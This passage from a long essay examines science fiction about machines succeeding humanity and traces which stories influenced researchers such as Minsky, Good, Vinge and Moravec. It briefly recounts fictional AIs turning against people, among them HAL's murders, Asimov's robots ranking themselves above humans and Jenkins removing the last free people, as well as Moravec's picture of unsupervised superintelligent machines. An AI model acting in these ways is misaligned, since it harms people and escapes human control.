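- Memories and many basic desires remain.
- Many relationships continue.
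- The change makes sense as part of the person's life story.

He does not think all seven are necessary. Fowler keeps his memories and his friendship with his dog, Towser, but the converter changes him all at once, he does not know what he will become, and nobody asks for the dog's consent. The children in *Childhood's End* do much worse. They do not choose the change, they abandon their parents, and they soon have no separate lives that the change could be part of.

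### Whether converts can judge

Nobody in *City* regrets becoming a Loper, but this is not strong evidence that the Lopers are better off, because the converter also changed the minds that make the judgment. In his new body, Fowler decides that the old one had always ached without his noticing. A drug that made people despise their former lives would produce the same testimony, as does the humanoids' surgery.

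Bostrom takes his epigraph from the philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would loathe returning even to the brightest throne in the world. That loathing might show that angels have better lives, or only that an hour as an angel leaves a person unable to enjoy being a monarch.

Bostrom's argument relies partly on the idea that people who have experienced a condition are better judges of it than people who have not. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who have it find their lives worth living. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged eighty to ninety-eight. About 41 per cent of them would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and as a group they would give up much less time than the people who spoke for them had assumed. Bostrom admits that such evidence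 does not prove that anything is valuable, because even the best judges available are not perfectly rational or well informed and might change their minds if they were.

Those who trust the converts can reply that growing up has the same effect. A child cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and puberty changes what the child wants before it brings any understanding. Adults who approve of growing up are judging it with minds that it has changed. Bostrom uses the comparison mainly to answer the worry that the person might not survive the change, but it works here too. If changing people's minds in this way made them worthless as judges of the change, no adult's view that it is good to grow up would count.

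This reply shows that converts' approval counts for something, but not how much. Adults remember being children and can still enjoy simple pleasures. Bostrom himself observes that someone who has learned to like Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. Adults can also explain many of their preferences to a ten-year-old, even if they don't persuade the child. A convert's approval is therefore better evidence when the convert can still remember and understand the old point of view.

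By this test, Fowler is a fairly good witness. He remembers his human life, and in "Paradise" he becomes human again and still recommends Jupiter. Williamson's Sledge is a very poor one, because the humanoids operated on him to make him content and removed the memories he would need for a comparison. The minds that fused with AC say nothing. Frost, after five minutes as a man, complains that he could not measure anything. That complaint is fair by a machine's standards, but it would be a strange reason for a human being to give up human life.

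Another objection is that a creature's approval matters less than its nature. A clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, however well the rhododendron grew, because a clover does well by being a healthy clover. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, have interests in a literal sense, which may include an interest in becoming something else. Simak gives some support to both sides, since Bruce Webster teaches the dog Nathaniel to talk but tells him to go on thinking dog thoughts, while Towser, on Jupiter, refuses to be a dog again.

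Clarke also compares his children's transformation to growing up, as his title suggests, but the comparison fits them less well than it fits Fowler, because adults can go home and talk to their parents. Huntington contrasts Clarke's scheme with Plato's story of the cave, in which someone who has escaped and seen the sun has a duty to go back and tell the others. Fowler does go back, but none of the children returns from the Overmind, and Huntington argues that the human state and the higher one have too little in common for anyone to communicate between them. He believes that something human survives in the Overmind, and he may be right, but neither the parents nor the reader can check.

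### Kindness and shared values

A successor can be kind to people yet care about almost nothing they value. Williamson prepares the reader for this in the first pages of "With Folded Hands", as printed in Astounding Science Fiction. Underhill whistles while he mends a sagging screen on the kitchen door, because he enjoys using his hands. As a boy he wanted to build nuclear power plants, and his family expects his daughter to become a great musician. The humanoids' sales brochure has pictures of a young woman bending over a stove, hammering a typewriter and toiling at a factory machine. In the pictures beside these, she relaxes, lies on a beach and dances while humanoids do the work. Many people would gladly give up the jobs shown, but the brochure doesn't picture anyone doing the kind of household repair that Underhill enjoys.

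Troynovant finds the same basic points in the humanoids' motto and Asimov's Three Laws. Neither mentions friendship, knowledge or music, and a robot could follow either set of rules perfectly without understanding why people want to live.

Other successors share human values without being kind to humans. Lem's robots have love, vanity and court manners, but find humans disgusting. Asimov's two Georges judge people by intelligence, maturity and responsibility, qualities most people would say they admire, and decide that robots come first. In "Aesop", Jenkins shares the Websters' belief that killing is wrong, so he removes the last free people from the Earth.

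The difference between kindness only to humans and kindness to all creatures matters most after people have gone. If the last person in the humanoids' care died, their directive would give them nothing more to do. The Dogs still feed the wolves, though they have had no humans to be kind to for thousands of years.

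## Readers who became AI researchers and futurists

Several people who read science fiction as children later built robots, founded AI laboratories or forecast that machines would succeed humanity. It is hard to establish how much the fiction influenced them. The best evidence is a reader's own account of what a particular story led them to do. Praise for a story is weaker evidence, since the reader may have liked it because they already agreed with its ideas. A likeness between a story and a later forecast is weaker still, since two people can reach the same idea separately or both take it from someone else.

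Even readers who say science fiction magazines led them to their careers may be wrong, because they can't know what they would have done without them. Interviewers also talk mostly to people who became successful. *Childhood's End* was a bestseller, but almost none of the people who bought it went on to build robots.

### Robert Ettinger and the frozen professor

The clearest case of influence is about freezing the dead. In July 1931, when Robert Ettinger was twelve, *Amazing Stories* printed "The Jameson Satellite" by Neil R. Jones. The story begins with mammoths preserved in ice since ancient times. Professor Jameson has his corpse sent into orbit so that the cold of space will preserve it in the same way. Forty million years later, humanity is extinct, and he is found by the Zoromes, travellers who have moved their brains from bodies of flesh into metal ones. They revive his brain, give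 it a metal body and take him exploring.

Ettinger, who became a physics teacher, later recalled seeing at once that Jones had missed the point of his own idea. If aliens could revive a frozen man, then people could freeze their dead and wait for human doctors to learn how to revive them. He put the idea into a story in 1948 and argued for it in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), the book that started the cryonics movement. There is little reason to doubt his account, since he named the story, explained what he took from it, and was writing about freezing long before it made him known. But he wanted people to survive, so he had no use for the rest of the plot, in which kindly machine-bodied beings wander a universe without them.

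Asimov read the story at eleven. HiLobrow's *Radium Age 100 (55)* (2015) quotes him as saying the Zoromes gave him his "feeling for benevolent robots who could serve man with decency". But the Zoromes are explorers who treat Jameson as one of themselves, so "serve" doesn't describe them well. Asimov said this in the 1970s, after more than thirty years of writing about robot servants, and he may have been projecting his own robots onto Jones's.

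He also gave other explanations. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should not be sympathetic just because it was nice, and that engineers should build it to safety standards like any other machine. He had also begun his first robot story soon after reading about Adam Link. All three could have influenced him, but he probably could not have said how much each did.

### Marvin Minsky and "Runaround"

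Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory in 1959, gave the best-known account of being influenced by an Asimov story. Soon after Asimov died in April 1992, Minsky told the *New York Times* that after "Runaround" appeared in March 1942, when he was fourteen, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. He wondered what robots would think about and how anyone could give them common sense or emotions. The story could well prompt such questions, because the men in it have to work out why a robot keeps circling a pool.

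People are generous in tributes, but Minsky's other work that year supports what he said. He had just written a novel, *The Turing Option*, with Harry Harrison, the anthologist who had commissioned Simak's "Epilog". The publisher's editor had wanted to cut some of the chapters. In a note to them, Minsky (1992) explains that they deal with a problem Asimov had explored: how to keep a robot or a person from going insane. He planned another book on the subject and thought the only right title was Asimov's word "Robopsychology". He and Harrison had wanted to show Asimov the chapters, but Asimov was too ill.

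In interviews recorded in January 2011, when he was eighty-three, Minsky credited a wider range of writers. In *Reading HG Wells as a child*, he says that many things he did had an element that came from the science fiction he read as a boy, and he names Wells and Jules Verne. In Web of Stories' *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, he says that he had run out of classics by about 1940, when Asimov and Heinlein renewed his interest. From then on he read little except science and science fiction. He thought other novels all told the same story, in which not very interesting people make a mistake and either recover or die.

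In *Olaf Stapledon's science fiction*, Minsky (2011) says that Stapledon may have been one of the first to imagine humans evolving into something superintelligent, but that he himself preferred Clarke's treatment of the future. He does not say that he got an idea from either writer. When *Discover* asked whether science fiction had influenced his work, he replied that it was about the only thing he read.

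Minsky expected machine heirs and welcomed them. In a 1994 essay (excerpted on the website Afflictor), he imagined "mind-children" that think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. He ended it by predicting that robots would inherit the Earth and be our children. He told Discover that humans are not the end of evolution, and that people might need better physicists in case the Sun died out. Minsky was a friend of Asimov and may have been thinking of "The Last Question", in which Lupov also worries about the Sun dying out, but he did not mention the story there.

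### The advisers to *2001*

Minsky was already an established researcher when Kubrick began work on *2001*, so the film cannot have drawn him into the field. He had a small influence on the film. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalls that Kubrick was touring laboratories to find out whether computers could draw the film's graphics. Kubrick decided that human animators were better, but he had become curious about AI and invited Minsky to the studio. Kubrick asked him whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be very good but doubted that they would understand much of what they said.

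Minsky also sketched the mechanical hands of the ship's small pods, probably on the back of an envelope, and Kubrick built them that way. When Minsky saw a computer covered in coloured labels on the set, he told Kubrick that a real one would probably be a lot of little black boxes. Kubrick scrapped the set and made a plainer one. Kubrick would not tell him what HAL was going to do, so Minsky contributed nothing to the plot of HAL's secret orders and the murders.

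The statistician I. J. Good also advised Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. During the Second World War, Good had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, for a time as the main statistician in a team led by the mathematician Alan Turing (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). According to his Virginia Tech obituary, *In Memoriam* (2009), he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on the film. But Kubrick was making it near London, and another Virginia Tech page places the work before Good left Oxford for the United States that year. The second page's claim that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good's mind is a guess.

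Good had published his main idea in 1965, three years before the film. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make.

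In the paper, Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and he advised his readers to take science fiction seriously at times. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" and "The Last Question" had described computers that design better computers, but Good credited the genre with a warning about controlling machines. His paper had opened by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1998 note, however, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

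Clarke put both advisers into the novel, where Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to make neural networks generate themselves. The film then reached a younger generation. Stephen Wolfram, who became a computer scientist, remembers in *Learning about the Future from 2001* (2018) that he saw it at age eight in an almost empty cinema. He was already studying everything he could about space, so the film appealed to an existing interest. Rodney Brooks, who saw it as a teenager in Australia and later directed MIT's AI laboratory, has credited HAL with making him want to build intelligent machines. Garfinkel, in a 1997 *Wired* article, says that Clarke and Kubrick tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could be in 2001. This realism may have impressed a future engineer more than the murders HAL commits.

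### Vernor Vinge and Campbell's refusal

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the idea of the technological singularity, the moment when minds greater than human ones make the future impossible to predict. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he describes himself as a child of the 1950s who read everything he could by people much smarter than he was. In 1966, Campbell printed Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in *Analog*, a story about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer makes it as clever as a person. The obvious sequel was a story about a person with the same link, and Vinge once tried something similar. He recalled that Campbell began the rejection letter by telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story.

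Vinge came to agree. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* quotes a passage in which Vinge calls the arrival of greater minds "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. He says that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that people would be in the dog's position.

This was strange advice from Campbell, who had put superhuman machines into his own stories in the 1930s. He had kept the most powerful of them, the golden sphere in "The Last Evolution", at a distance and told the story through a lesser machine. Vinge's conclusion is also an objection to most fiction about benevolent heirs, since Jenkins, Frost and AC all act for reasons a reader can follow. If Vinge was right, a writer can make a much greater mind seem kind only by making it less intelligent, and cannot know how a real one would behave.

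Vinge is the only source for what the letter said. He described an editor's influence and did not claim that any story had given him the idea. In 1999 he told Salon that the people building new technology had absorbed science fiction's habit of inventing scenarios, which made it hard for writers to keep ahead of them. But readers could learn that habit from any sort of science fiction, including stories with a malign artificial intelligence, such as Vinge's own "True Names" (1981), which Salon mentions.

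### Hans Moravec's three free books

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the forecast that most resembles these stories. In *Mind Children* (1988) and later books, he predicted that robots would equal human intelligence by about 2040, support humanity in a long retirement, and then spread through space. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he said the first of these robots would start with "our values, skills and dreams", and compared them to dutiful children caring for ageing parents. He thought producing such offspring would be the greatest success humanity could have.

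Some of Moravec's machines are less dutiful. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, he imagines a robot-run company going bankrupt and leaving its research division unsupervised in space, where it becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

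In about 1993, Blair asked Moravec whether science fiction writers had influenced his work. Moravec replied that when he was about ten, his mother had let him choose three free books from a book club. He did not know any of the authors, so he picked the books that looked thickest in the advertisement. They were *Childhood's End*, a van Vogt trilogy that included *The World of Null-A*, and an *Astounding* anthology, and he reread them at least six or seven times. The anthology may have been the one Campbell edited in 1952, which contained Asimov's "Nightfall" and Sturgeon's "Thunder and Roses" but none of the "City" stories.

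Moravec said that *The World of Null-A* affected him more than most stories, though he did not think it was very good. In the novel, a giant computer runs a contest that decides people's places in society. Moravec identified with the computer, which he found more real than anything else in the book, and he said the notion of creating an intelligent machine stayed with him. However, the computer judges people rather than replacing them. He mentioned *Childhood's End*, which does describe the replacement of humanity, only in a list of books that had a wonderful effect on him.

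Moravec's interest was also older than his reading, though van Vogt's computer may have given him a clearer ambition. He told Christopher, in *Hans Moravec*, that he had been interested in bringing lifeless matter to life since at least the age of four, when his father helped him build a "dancing man" from a construction set. As a child he was very disappointed to realize that he was not a robot himself. At ten, about when the books arrived, he made a toy robot out of scrap metal.

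When Moravec defended his forecasts, he usually argued from evolution and engineering. He told Platt that, to estimate when machines would catch up, he had collected a hundred data points on the past progress of computers and compared computer vision with the human retina. His ideas also resemble several works that he did not mention to these interviewers. In high school he asked at what point a person would stop being human if his neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial ones. Bernal had proposed a similar replacement in 1929. Blair prints a passage in which an expanding "cyberspace" consumes the universe but stores whatever it meets, so that entire biospheres live on inside it without noticing the change, a little like the Memory Banks of Diaspar. Moravec could have taken both ideas from books or worked them out himself.

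Clarke borrowed from Moravec at least once, citing him in the novel *The Fountains of Paradise* (1979). Moravec had worked out the mathematics of a new kind of space elevator after a suggestion by John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory.

Nearly all this testimony dates from the 1990s. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) notes that Moravec had been publicly silent for almost two decades before agreeing in April 2026 to an interview with another journalist. Gwern asks what convinced Moravec in the 1970s that computing power mattered most.

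### Ray Kurzweil and the heads of AI companies

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who brought ideas like Moravec's to a much larger public, expects intelligence to spread outward until it fills the universe, much as it does in "The Last Question." But at the beginning of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he credits different childhood reading, the Tom Swift Jr. series. In these books a young inventor gets out of every predicament by having the right idea, and his machines never replace him. Kurzweil started reading them at about eight and took from them his faith in the power of ideas.

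The heads of AI companies have tended to name other books. Elon Musk wrote in 2018 that Asimov's "Foundation" series and the Zeroth Law were fundamental to the creation of his rocket company, SpaceX. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both spoken admiringly of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987. The novels describe vastly intelligent machines that look after a civilization of people who mostly enjoy themselves. They are closer to Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" than to "The Last Question", because people still exist alongside the machines.

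Ideas about succession now circulate in Silicon Valley even among people who haven't read the stories. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner party there at which the host marvelled that those present, who all worked in AI, were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their own minds instead. The host may have read Clarke or Asimov, but could have picked up the idea from Moravec, Kurzweil or conversation.

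### Puzzles and successions

Readers who say a story changed what they did mostly credit stories about one striking machine or technique: Jones's frozen professor, the robot in "Runaround", van Vogt's computer and HAL. Joseph Engelberger, whose company put the first industrial robots into factories in the early 1960s, likewise credited Asimov's robot stories. None of these readers credits "City" or "The Last Question" with changing what he did. Moravec includes only one story about humanity's replacement among his formative books, *Childhood's End*, and its heirs are not machines.

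Asimov's puzzles probably appealed to engineers because they could try to solve them. A reader of "Runaround" can look for a better way to balance the robot's rules. Professional engineers were still doing this in 1993, when Roger Clarke's article in *IEEE Computer* treated Asimov's stories as experiments with information technology. "The Last Question" gives an engineer very little to work on, since AC is in hyperspace and Asimov does not reveal how it solved the problem.

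The puzzles may also get more credit than they deserve, because journalists often ask roboticists about Asimov and the Three Laws but seldom about Simak's *City*. AMNH's *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, a museum page, says that "Runaround" inspired some of the biggest thinkers in robotics and AI, but Minsky is the only major figure here who named that story. Stories of succession might also have influenced readers without their noticing. Someone who grew fond of Jenkins at twelve might find a future without people less frightening at forty, yet have no single moment to describe to an interviewer.

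### Geraci and the religious hopes of robotics

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks fiction influenced robotics in roughly this indirect way. In a paper on robots and the sacred, he says science fiction has been "of decisive importance" to the development of technology, including robotics and AI. He discusses the theologian Anne Foerst's work on Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks's group built at MIT. Foerst used Rudolf Otto's theory that people experience the holy as both terrifying and fascinating. Critics disputed her use of Otto, and Geraci answers them with examples from novels and films in which intelligent machines both threaten to destroy people and promise to save them.

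In his later book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci argues that science fiction carries a "camouflaged sacred" into technological research. The phrase appears in the study questions of Augsburg University's *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*. According to another paper by Geraci, popular books on robotics and AI almost uniformly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but keep the themes of apocalyptic religion. Moravec and Kurzweil, for instance, look forward to a world transformed by technology, where minds escape their mortal bodies.

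Among these readers, Moravec offers the best support for Geraci. Moravec, who later wrote *Mind Children*, read *Childhood's End* at least six times. Samuelson had called the novel a religious fable, and Moravec may have absorbed religious hopes from it without noticing.

But the evidence is only a resemblance and proof that he knew the book, and he gave more credit to van Vogt's computer. A forecaster could also have taken hopes of immortality straight from religion, which most people in the United States encountered well before they read Clarke. Or he could have drawn on neither, since people who fear death don't need a tradition to make them want to live longer. A recent podcast interview with Geraci, Hunger for Wholeness, discusses the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley as well as Wiener and Turing, so he is interested in routes besides fiction. He took another route himself,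 telling AI and Faith that he had read science fiction since childhood but became interested in apocalyptic views of technology only in graduate school, when he read Moravec.

### Common sources, faulty memories and opposite lessons

Some similarities between the stories and the forecasts probably come from books that both writers and researchers had read. Stapledon's work overwhelmed Clarke, and Minsky knew it too. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control eventually, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Good had worked with Turing and did not need science fiction magazines to learn about intelligent machines. When Clarke predicted in 1961 that machines would replace people, he cited Wiener and von Neumann, whose work any AI researcher of the time would have known.

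Readers also misremember old stories. In the 2011 interviews, Minsky described a story by Wells in which an electrical accident turns a man into his own mirror image, so that ordinary food makes him ill. Wells did write about a reversed man, in "The Plattner Story" (1896), but the electrical accident and the trouble with food come from Clarke's "Technical Error" (1946). Minsky seems to have merged the two and attributed the result to Wells, whom he read first. He was also inconsistent about Clarke himself, saying in one recording that Clarke lived on his third floor for a period and in another that he stayed for a few days.

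Moravec told Blair that van Vogt's thinking machine was an extrapolation from the first electronic computers. But *The World of Null-A* ran in *Astounding* from August to October 1945, several months before the public heard about ENIAC, the first famous electronic computer. Real computers existed by the time Moravec read the book, and he naturally assumed van Vogt had known about them. Both mistakes make it risky to rely on an old man's account of which story gave him which idea, though they don't mean the stories had no effect on these men.

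The same works also led readers in different directions. Brooks watched HAL murder a crew in Kubrick's film and came away wanting to build intelligent machines, while Good learned from science fiction to worry about control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has said that reading Vinge's account of the singularity as a teenager set the course of his life. He spent several years trying to create superhuman AI as soon as possible before deciding that it would be a catastrophe.
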